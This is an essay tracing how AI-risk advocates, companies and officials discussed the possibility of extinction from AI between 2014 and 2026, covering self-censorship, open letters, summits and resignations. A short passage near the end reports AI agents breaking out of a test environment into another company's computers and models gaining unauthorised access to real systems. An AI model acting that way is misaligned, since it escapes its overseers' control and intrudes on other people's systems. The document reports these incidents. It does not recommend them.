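Hurford made the best-known case for rationing odd opinions in *You have a set amount of “weirdness points”. Spend them wisely* (2014). Hurford argued that people are less willing to consider an idea that sounds weird, however good the evidence, and that one odd belief makes the rest of a person seem odd, while someone who is conventional in most ways gets a better hearing for an unusual view. Hurford therefore advised effective altruists to limit the unusual views they voice and choose them carefully. A campaigner who followed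 this advice might avoid mentioning AI when asking a legislator to prepare for pandemics. Hurford called the evidence for the idea decent but "not great", and wanted market research on how weird particular beliefs seem.

The advice can also favour speaking about extinction, since someone who thinks AI is the most important problem could spend every point on it. But people who work on AI policy face a similar choice within their subject, because talking about extinction might reduce their influence over smaller measures. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue from late 2023, OliviaJ described becoming more sympathetic, after moving to Washington, to colleagues who kept quiet about the risk. OliviaJ had heard second-hand that a congressional office took one of its staffers less seriously after they mentioned existential risk. Other staffers said the topic would be poorly received,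 though they gave no examples.

The risk was also hard to explain, because it takes many steps to show how AI might take over and several more to connect that to the policy an official is considering. OliviaJ was often tempted to mention extinction briefly and move on to terrorists or foreign adversaries misusing AI, which was also a real concern and much easier to follow.

The other speaker, Habryka, who runs LessWrong, could forgive that more easily than active concealment. He said people in AI governance had spent about five years urging others to talk less about existential risk and stay out of the media, for fear of looking "like clowns". Some in Washington also asked friends to hide their links to effective altruism. The movement's reputation had suffered when FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by one of its main donors, collapsed in a fraud. Habryka feared that officials who discovered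 a hidden network of allies would never trust its members again.

### Fear of starting a race

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) catalogued the harms that spreading true information can cause. One is the attention hazard, which *Types of information hazards* summarises as the risk that comes from drawing attention to a powerful idea, even one that people already know. Superintelligence is an obvious candidate. A government warned that such a system could overpower humanity also learns that it would be immensely powerful, and may decide to build it before a rival does. Investors could draw a similar conclusion, and a warning meant to slow AI down would then speed it up.

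Some people kept quiet because they expected their warning to be dismissed and ridiculed. Others feared that their audience would believe AI could be powerful but not that it was dangerous, and would race to build it. OliviaJ disliked asking people to stay quiet to avoid embarrassment, but leaned towards accepting it when the worry was that governments would accelerate AI. That worry was more reasonable when few governments had heard of the idea. Another warning can add little to the interest of states and companies that are already competing openly to build advanced AI.

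### Employers and influence from the inside

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (October 2023), Leahy and Alfour described what they had heard from investors, politicians and people working on AI safety. The two ran Conjecture, an AI company that favoured a halt to the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Many of the people they spoke to said they were playing an "inside game", choosing their words tactically and hoping to keep their ties with the leading AI companies, press those companies to be careful, and seem reasonable to politicians. According to Leahy and Alfour, some company leaders said privately that a saner world would stop AGI progress, but would not say so publicly because it would hurt them in the race to build AGI.

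This is a second-hand account by opponents of the strategy, and it came almost three years before Anthropic staff made public statements about the risk in September 2026. It also doesn't show which employees chose to be discreet and which had signed agreements like those the OpenAI whistleblowers complained of. Conjecture may itself have been tempted by the same strategy. Habryka said a member of its staff had pressed LessWrong to delete comments critical of OpenAI, because they would antagonise people there and disrupt Conjecture's own inside plans. OliviaJ, a former Conjecture employee, had heard a somewhat different story.

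A commenter under *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* argued that the inside game had helped campaigners, who constantly quote AI executives acknowledging the danger. The commenter thought campaigners would have a much harder time if companies such as Meta and Nvidia led the field and called the danger science fiction. This is a good argument for having worried people at the top of AI companies but a poor one for their keeping quiet, since campaigners can only quote executives who have spoken.

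### Doubt about one's own judgement

At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Gary Peters asked about "apocalyptic" risks from AI and how soon they might arrive. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, began his answer with "I don't know", which could have been either caution or evasion. Some commenters under Leahy and Alfour's essay suspected that he was more worried than he let on. One commenter pointed out that the question had ended by asking about timing, which he could well have been unsure about. Another noted that the two witnesses before him had played down apocalyptic risks and that he had passed up a chance to disagree, which the commenter considered hiding but not lying.

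Other people were confident about the danger but didn't know what to advocate in public. One commenter said serious AI safety people had told them that humanity should stop but can't, and that a failed attempt might make extinction more likely, for instance by pushing AI research underground or into countries with looser rules.

### The case against silence

Katja Grace (2022), who leads the large surveys of AI researchers, wrote in *Let’s think about slowing down AI* that people who fear a machine will seize control of the world can try to build a safer one first, or try to prevent anyone from building the dangerous one. The second option seemed to her an obvious one to consider, but people worried about AI tended to dismiss it even among themselves. When she shared the essay, she remarked that people had "like eighteen reasons" to dismiss the idea out of hand, and that she disputed them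 (the remark is preserved in peterhartree (2022), *Katja Grace*). Her evidence was her impression that people moved towards her view over months of conversation. Those people may not have been hiding anything, since they had ruled out the policy before examining it.

Leahy and Alfour made the harsher accusation that anyone who hides a belief in a way that predictably misleads others is lying, whatever the motive. They were thinking of people who privately wanted AGI progress to stop but publicly promoted responsible scaling policies, under which a company promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. Outsiders who heard the endorsements concluded that most experts thought development could safely continue, and then told Leahy and Alfour that theirs was a minority view. If that is right, each person who softens the message makes it harder for the next person to state it plainly.

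Paul Christiano had been open about the danger and disagreed with Leahy and Alfour about the remedy, yet they called his silence the "loudest" of all. He replied that he had never hidden his views, and that he often said building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk, though a pause would be costly and politically difficult. His estimates of the danger were so public that ControlAI, a campaign group whose director also worked at Conjecture, had sent a truck around London's Parliament Square playing a video of them.

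Other commenters made the same distinction in general terms, arguing that someone who would prefer a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15 as long as they do not deny wanting more. Another commenter, who worked for Christiano, objected to the word "lying", arguing that a person who treats an opponent's words as a calculated move can no longer learn anything from them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI, rejected the weirdness argument as a matter of policy. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba recalled that several people had advised the institute to save its credibility and stay well within the Overton window, the range of political positions that don't seem extreme. Duleba gave three reasons for refusing. First, many other organisations were already taking the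 pragmatic route, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but presented a watered-down version in public. Second, audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. Third, officials need to hear the full reason for a global shutdown before such a large request makes sense to them.

The last reason is the strongest, but it depends on what the speaker wants. A campaigner for routine safety inspections can make a good case without mentioning extinction. MIRI accepted that speaking candidly might lose it some invitations in the short term. It also asked people who had long kept quiet about the risk to raise it with friends and family and report what happened.

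### How officials reacted to plain statements

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (June 2025), MIRI's president, Nate Soares, described a dinner at which he had urged the guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest statement any guest made was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity in a process that could start within three years. Soares concluded that speakers who seem ashamed of a belief teach listeners to treat it as shameful.

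Nate Soares also pointed to the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of the seven or so national security professionals he remembered approaching, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and few celebrities replied to cold emails. Soares reported these refusals himself, but his record of whom he had approached "devolved into chaos", so nobody can calculate an overall response rate. The endorsements also don't show how the same readers would have reacted to a milder book.

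Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risk. Soares had urged its drafters to be more explicit about extinction and to demand stronger rules. The friend, who helped to write the bill, thought the veto proved Soares wrong, because a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares blamed the bill's mildness. He thought that politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz, who were discussing AI regulation as an obstacle to competition with China, had evidently not understood that the danger was extinction, and were unlikely to learn this from a demand for annual safety reports. He admitted that the case did not favour either view. The friend was later impressed by the book's endorsements, but cautioned that even if candour worked in 2025, it might have failed in 2023.

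Even when an official discusses the danger, his intentions can be unclear. When an interviewer asked Vice President J.D. Vance whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Some of Soares's friends took this as a sign that Vance was intent on racing, while Soares was encouraged that Vance was discussing the real problem. Both interpretations are plausible, and someone worried about attention hazards would predict something close to the two combined.

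Akash's meetings in Washington give some support to speaking openly about the risk. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, discusses the 50 to 70 he held in May and June 2023. The vast majority of the AI governance colleagues he had consulted beforehand had never spoken to congressional staff, so any fears they had about how staff would react did not come from experience. Akash found the Overton window "extremely wide" and many people eager to learn. But staffers get a lot of practice at listening politely, and a reply to his account warned that offices hire many of them for their skill at pretending to listen.

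ControlAI therefore looked for more than politeness from the lawmakers it briefed. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by a policy adviser who posts as leticiagarcia (2025), describes briefings with members of the British and devolved parliaments between late 2024 and May 2025. Others had told the group that no lawmaker would support a statement with wording as strong as "extinction risk", but one in three of those it met publicly supported one. This is the best evidence in these accounts, because signing publicly carries some political risk.

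This is still an advocacy group's report on its own work, and the lawmakers had agreed to a meeting. The adviser also showed them the 2023 statement and its list of famous signatories instead of opening with a personal claim that AI could kill everyone. People who kept quiet in 2014 had no such statement to show, which suggests that how strange a warning sounds depends partly on who has already given it.

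### When everyone misjudges everyone else

When people keep their worries private, others who share those worries may keep quiet too. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance when, as *Phantom Consensus* (2026) defines it, people privately hold one view but wrongly infer that others hold a different one. Their public behaviour then misrepresents what the group thinks. The classic study is Prentice and Miller's work on drinking at Princeton University, which *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarises. Students rated themselves as less comfortable with campus drinking than they believed the average student was. In a part of the study about a ban on beer kegs, those who felt out of step with their peers were less likely to act on their opinions and felt more alienated from the university.

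People who fear AI risk could stay quiet because each underestimates how many others share the fear. Suppose eight of ten people in a legislator's office privately fear that AI will cause extinction, and each would speak up if they thought at least four colleagues agreed. Each hears nobody mention it and guesses that only one or two colleagues are worried. All eight stay silent, which seems to confirm the guess. This would be worse if people also had weirdness budgets, voicing only a few unusual views so that others keep taking them seriously. *Socially optimal weirdness* points out that if everyone argues for one unusual cause and takes the common position on everything else, conformity will determine almost every view expressed in public.

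A few public statements could break the pattern by showing people who stay quiet that others share their concern, and ControlAI describes its aim as building "common knowledge" of the risk. But people who stay quiet have not necessarily misjudged one another. Soares says that some members of Congress praised his book in private but would not endorse it in public. They may have underestimated their colleagues' concern, been right that their voters would disapprove, or praised the book only to be polite.

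To tell these apart, researchers have to ask people both what they believe and what they think others believe. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) did this in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey of natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots, conducted a few months before ChatGPT appeared. They analysed responses from 327 people, about 5 percent of eligible researchers. Fifty-eight percent agreed that understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority for the field, and respondents predicted roughly the same split among their colleagues. The method could detect serious misjudgements, because it found them on other questions. For example, respondents expected 47 percent of colleagues to agree that scaling up existing techniques would solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17 percent did.

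This is evidence against pluralistic ignorance about AGI among these researchers, at a time when many people supposedly thought the subject too strange to raise. Most of them followed their field on Twitter, where they may have seen the disagreement. The result does not directly apply to views about extinction. In the same survey, 36 percent thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, but Michael and colleagues do not compare this figure with respondents' predictions when they discuss it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* later found that 77 percent of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but this figure measures only the experts' own opinions.

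Researchers have measured how people misjudge each other's opinions about climate change, but there appears to be no comparable survey of AI company staff or legislators. The same pair of questions would work in a parliament: how worried are you about extinction from AI, and what share of your colleagues would give the same answer?

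## How the subject reached officials and the press, 2014 to 2023

Warnings that machines could take over are almost as old as the electronic computer. In a lecture in Manchester in about 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human abilities, and said people should expect them to take control at some stage. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in Wired magazine that people should give up some research in robotics, genetics and nanotechnology because it might drive them extinct. Joy's essay started a lively debate, but extinction from AI did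 not become a regular subject for governments or newspapers.

### Famous outsiders and cautious insiders, 2014 and 2015

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* that a machine far more intelligent than people might wipe them out while pursuing almost any goal. That August the entrepreneur Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter and said AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he compared developing AI to summoning a demon. In December, when the BBC asked the physicist Stephen Hawking about the new software that helped him speak, he said full artificial intelligence could end the human race.

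These remarks made headlines because the three men were famous, but none of them was an AI researcher, which probably made the remarks easier to dismiss. Many leading researchers did sign an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in January 2015, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Yann LeCun of Facebook. But in it they asked only for research on making AI safe and beneficial, and warned of nothing worse than "potential pitfalls". Sam Altman, who ran a startup investment firm at the time, went further. He wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He helped to found OpenAI at the end of that year.

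In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He was treating the danger as possible but so distant that working on it now would be silly. Stuart Russell later replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

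In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award, a mock prize for opponents of progress, to "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse. Later that year, President Obama said in an interview with Wired that he had told his national security team not to worry much yet about machines taking over the world, and to concentrate on hostile groups breaking into computer systems.

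These reactions show that a prominent researcher could joke about the danger in public without obvious consequences, and that a think tank could ridicule people for raising it. But they are poor evidence of what researchers believed. In Katja Grace's first survey, also in 2016, the median researcher gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction.

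### The pause letter and the White House briefing

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The letter asked whether people should let machines fill information channels with propaganda, automate all jobs, or develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace humanity. It also mentioned losing control of civilisation, but did not use the word "extinction".

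Bengio, Russell, Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, as did Huw Price, who later criticised *Nature*'s editorial. By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures. Within days of publication it corrected misunderstandings in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), explaining that it did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on sale. On the day the FAQs appeared, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors published a statement objecting to the letter, whose first citation was their paper on the dangers of language models.

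Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign for the opposite reason. He wrote in TIME on 29 March that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He argued that the most likely result of building a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die." He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, and said countries in the agreement should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Two days later he added that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons, though some readers had concluded that he had, and that he did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

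Peter Doocy of Fox News raised both documents at the White House press briefing on 30 March. He first asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the government would regulate AI, as a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted. The American Presidency Project's transcript marks no laughter at this point. Jean-Pierre described the administration's blueprint for an AI bill of rights and a process for coordinating federal agencies' work. Doocy then quoted Yudkowsky's prediction and asked whether she agreed that it "does not sound good". The transcript marks laughter four times in the rest of the exchange. Jean-Pierre laughed too, and remarked on Doocy's delivery. When he said, "It sounds crazy. But is it?", she returned to the coordination process, and ended by thanking him for "the drama".

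Within a couple of minutes, in front of the same reporters, Jean-Pierre gave a policy answer about the letter and a joking one about the prediction that everyone would die. This is good evidence that people in that room did not yet have to treat the prediction as serious. It is not enough to conclude that the White House found extinction ridiculous. Doocy had asked his question in a way that invited a laugh, and the reporter before him had asked whether the president would throw the first pitch at a baseball game. Jean-Pierre also said that the administration was taking AI "very seriously", but she was answering a question about whether AI could become self-aware, and Yudkowsky had written that none of the danger depended on machines being conscious.

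Some of the press reported the exchange as comedy. Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* said his questions were about a "looming robot apocalypse", and the Independent put her laughter in the headline of Asher (2023), *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on a repost of Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023) compared the clip to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which politicians and television hosts shrug off a comet about to destroy the Earth. Another commenter was more troubled by the proposed airstrikes than by the laughter.

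The following Tuesday, a reporter asked President Biden whether AI was dangerous, and he replied, "It remains to be seen. Could be" (Miller, 2023, *Biden warns tech execs that sell A.I. products that they must address*).

### Hinton leaves Google

On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who had not signed the pause letter, had left Google. Hinton explained on Twitter that he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company. He denied leaving to criticise Google and said it had acted "very responsibly", as DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) recounts. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, thanked him and said the company was committed to a responsible approach.

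Many of the dangers Hinton warned about were near-term, including convincing fake images, lost jobs and misuse by "bad actors". But he also no longer thought it would be at least 30 to 50 years before machines might become more intelligent than people. He said scientists should not expand AI further until they understood whether they could control it.

The Associated Press' *'Godfather of AI' leaves Google, warns of tech's dangers* (2023) said that sounding the alarm about AI had become "a popular pastime", taken up by people as different as Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the 99-year-old Henry Kissinger. It added that insiders were attracting particular attention. Hinton had helped to develop the neural networks behind ChatGPT, so people could not dismiss him as an outsider to the technology, as they had Hawking. His account of why he left Google is also first-hand evidence that having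 an employer could limit what a worried researcher felt able to say.

### The one-sentence statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word warning, the *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The preface says that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement is meant to overcome this. It is also meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared the concern, which would counter any mistaken belief among them that few others did. In the announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers hoped to bring the subject "further into the overton window".

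Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that the organisers first showed the statement to a few well-known experts, including Hinton. It then reached the major AI laboratories, where some employees signed it. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the New York Times that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their worries only in private. That description fits Altman badly, since he had published his fears eight years earlier and had told a Senate subcommittee two weeks before the statement that the technology could "go quite wrong". It may fit some of the less famous signatories better, but the list of names does not record what they had said before.

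More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Hinton, Bengio and Russell. The centre also recruited well beyond computer science. Bill Gates signed, as did the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, professors at Chinese universities, a member of Congress and a former head of disarmament at the United Nations. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later argued that ordinary social harms could build up into an existential catastrophe, also signed, which suggests that the sentence could accommodate many different views of the danger. LeCun did not sign, and according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), nor did any leader of his employer, Meta.

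The next day a reporter asked John Kirby, the spokesman for the National Security Council, whether the council took the warning seriously. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), Kirby said that AI held both promise and peril and that the president wanted government and companies to deal with both. "So, yes, we're taking this extremely seriously," he said. The transcript marks laughter at other points in the briefing but not during this exchange.

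The tone was clearly different from that of the Doocy exchange two months earlier, but the comparison is imperfect. This time the reporter asked a straightforward question, and Kirby, a retired admiral, answered it instead of the press secretary. Kirby never said "extinction" himself, and "this" could have meant the risks of AI in general.

Pushback came quickly. LeCun told journalists in June that fears of AI taking over the world were "preposterously ridiculous", and *Nature*'s editorial appeared the same month. Price notes that a week after the editorial, the Washington Post ran a long article on how Stanford and other elite universities had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse". The article quoted critics who thought the claims sounded more like religion than research.

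### Von der Leyen, Sunak and Bletchley

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read out the whole statement in her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September. In the *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, the quotation comes in a passage on digital technology and making business easier. Just before it, she said AI would improve health care and productivity. The measures she discussed afterwards were not specifically about extinction. She praised the EU's AI Act, proposed an international panel of experts like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and offered AI startups the use of Europe's supercomputers.

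In Sunak (2023), *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered on 26 October, British prime minister Rishi Sunak listed weapons, terrorism and fraud, then turned to the "most unlikely but extreme cases", in which humanity could lose control of AI completely. He too read out the statement, then said that people need not lose sleep over this risk, that he did not want to be "alarmist", and that some experts thought it would never happen. He nevertheless thought leaders had a duty to act. He announced a national AI Safety Institute to test new models and said that Britain would not "rush to regulate".

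Sunak surrounded one sentence with many reassurances, evidently because he still expected trouble for raising the subject. He got some from Heale (2023), who suggested in the Spectator article *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* that "Dr Doom" would be an apt nickname. Other coverage was sober. The Independent, which in April had run a headline about Jean-Pierre's laughter, now published *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023).

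The speech was part of the preparation for the first international AI Safety Summit, which Britain held on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had broken codes during the war. Computer Weekly reported that the government had also published a paper on the most advanced AI systems to set the terms of the discussion. On the first day, ministers, executives and researchers met in groups to discuss different risks, including loss of control. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and of problems in keeping AI aligned with human intentions.

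The declaration that all the governments signed did not mention extinction, although two leaders had quoted the word in speeches. Without a record of the negotiations, it is impossible to tell whether a government asked to leave the word out or nobody proposed it.

The summit also drew opposition. More than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and individuals wrote to Sunak beforehand, calling it a missed opportunity. On the opening day Kamala Harris, the American vice president, gave a speech at the US embassy in London. She asked whether it was not existential for an elderly man when a faulty algorithm threw him off his health plan. Harris used the word "existential" for harms that the summit's critics wanted to discuss, though she did not deny that AI might endanger humanity.

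### Why officials could quote the May statement

The four main public warnings differed in several ways at once.

| Warning | Danger named | Request | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, January 2015 | "Potential pitfalls" | Research on safe and beneficial AI | Leading AI researchers, Hawking and Musk |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Loss of control of civilisation, among other harms | A pause of at least six months, by government order if necessary | Many researchers and public figures, few people from leading AI companies |
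| Yudkowsky's article, March 2023 | Death of everyone on Earth | An indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, enforced by airstrikes if necessary | One author |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Extinction | No specific policy | Heads of three leading AI companies, Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others |

The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. Hendrycks told Roose that a short text could unite experts who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies. A politician can also easily fit 22 words into a speech, but not a two-page letter. Yet the prediction that drew laughs in March was only six words long, so brevity alone cannot have been enough to get the statement taken seriously.

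There is better evidence that the signatories mattered, because Sunak gave them as his reason. He said that when so many of the biggest developers of a technology warn about it, leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously. Von der Leyen also introduced the quotation by saying who had signed it. Neither tried to explain how AI might cause extinction, and there is no explanation in the statement either. Both relied on the standing of the people who gave the warning, as a minister might when discussing a medical risk.

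The lack of a policy demand probably helped to get those signatures. Hendrycks said a menu of 30 interventions would have diluted the message. The three chief executives had not signed the pause letter, and a pause would have stopped their own companies' most ambitious work. Altman's public explanation was that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. A commercial motive is plausible but hard to prove. Governments could also easily adopt a sentence that asked for no particular law. Von der Leyen could quote it in support of the AI Act, and Sunak while promising not to rush into legislation.

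The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is harder to assess. In the Center for AI Safety's press release, Hendrycks pointed out that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and that countries had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war. The comparison plausibly moved extinction out of science fiction and into the group of dangers for which governments already have departments and treaties. But neither von der Leyen nor Sunak said it had persuaded them, and both took climate science as their model when they proposed a new institution. The comparison was also easy to exaggerate. The statement says only that reducing the risk should be a priority alongside the other two, which someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could accept. But the headline of the centre's own press release put the risk itself "on Scale with Nuclear War", and the Independent's headline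 in October made the same change.

Timing is an alternative to all these explanations. Between the March briefing and the May statement, millions more people tried chatbots, Hinton left Google, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Biden and Harris to discuss regulation. Asked about extinction, Kirby cited a White House meeting with technology executives as evidence that the administration was already at work. By then, the same signatories might have received much the same response to a differently worded statement, while the 22 words they did sign might have drawn laughter in 2015.

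## How leaders, companies and their staff spoke of the risk, 2024 to 2026

### The retreat

Three months after the Bletchley summit, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated in a report on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Its members thought it almost certain that existential risks would not appear within three years, and "highly likely" that they would not within ten. They accepted that the government had a duty to keep monitoring these risks, but wanted it to spend less effort on extreme dangers and more on opportunities and nearer-term problems, such as copyright.

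In California, state senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the model down. The aim was to prevent "critical harms", such as a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill, as did more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies, who wrote about biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. OpenAI, Meta and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed it.

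Shortly before deciding on SB 1047, Governor Newsom said he was weighing demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones. In his veto message of 29 September 2024, he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered only the largest models, regardless of how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks, including a model that escapes its developer's control. Both bills defined the danger in terms of deaths and financial damage, so legislators could vote on them without taking a position on extinction.

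National governments changed their tone more sharply. The organisers of the February 2025 summit in Paris called it the AI Action Summit, and J.D. Vance told the other delegations that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Yet only three months later he gave the interview in which he said he did not know whether the United States could pause. He would discuss loss of control with a journalist but evidently did not want it on the agenda when he was telling foreign governments to regulate less.

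Three days after Vance's speech, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Its researchers continued to study loss of control. The institute therefore dropped some immediate harms from its work, not the catastrophic risks, as the new name might suggest. In June the US government also removed "safety" from the name of its own institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

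Some politicians now described losing the race to build AI as a disaster. Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz* reported the senator's remark after a May 2025 hearing where Sam Altman and other technology executives testified.

### A bestseller and an unusual alliance

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for much the same prediction that had drawn laughter in the White House briefing room when Peter Doocy asked about it. The book reached the New York Times bestseller list, and major publications reviewed it at length. The Guardian's reviewer was sympathetic. New Scientist's headline began "No, AI isn't going to kill us all", and the Atlantic's was "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". Even the hostile reviewers explained the argument before rejecting it, whereas much of the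 coverage of Doocy's question had not explained it. This may reflect the format more than any new respect for the subject, since a book reviewer has to describe the book.

A month later the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Hinton, Bengio and Steve Wozniak signed it. So did Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; the retired admiral Mike Mullen; and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan.

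None of the three chief executives who had signed the one-sentence statement in 2023 signed this demand for a ban, but its signatories came from a much wider range of American politics. The preamble listed extinction last, after economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom, dignity and control, so Bannon and Rice may have feared quite different things. Most of the well-known political signatories were out of office and did not risk losing votes by signing.

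Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, returned to the dangers of AI in January 2026 with an essay of nearly 20,000 words. According to The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026), he thought people were considerably closer to real danger than in 2023. In February, Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team and warned in a post that "the world is in peril". About a million people saw the post within two days.

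### The July break-in and the employees' letter

In July 2026 AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke out of an OpenAI test environment and into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At about the same time, Anthropic announced that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. PBS reported that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring. People who worried about loss of control could now point to systems that had done serious things nobody asked them to do, though neither incident shows that AI could kill everyone.

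That month, employees of several leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said that competitive pressure was too strong for any company or country to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace" such work. An early copy had 1,171 signatures, and the total later passed 1,300.

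ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) went further than the letter, which asked only for the means to slow down. Someone could sign it while hoping never to use them. This modest request may help explain why the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. No leader at Meta had signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

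The letter does not mention extinction, but some signatories were blunter in the personal comments that appear with it. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that people had to coordinate to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed partly to establish "common knowledge", the same purpose the organisers of the 2023 statement had given.

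### Coxon, Hubinger and Marks

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes. He said Anthropic's staff had, but were trying to develop the technology before their rivals because they trusted none of them to be as careful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

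Coxon also claimed, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express fear in private. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, critics from another company, had made nearly the same accusation in 2023, but Coxon was describing people he had worked with.

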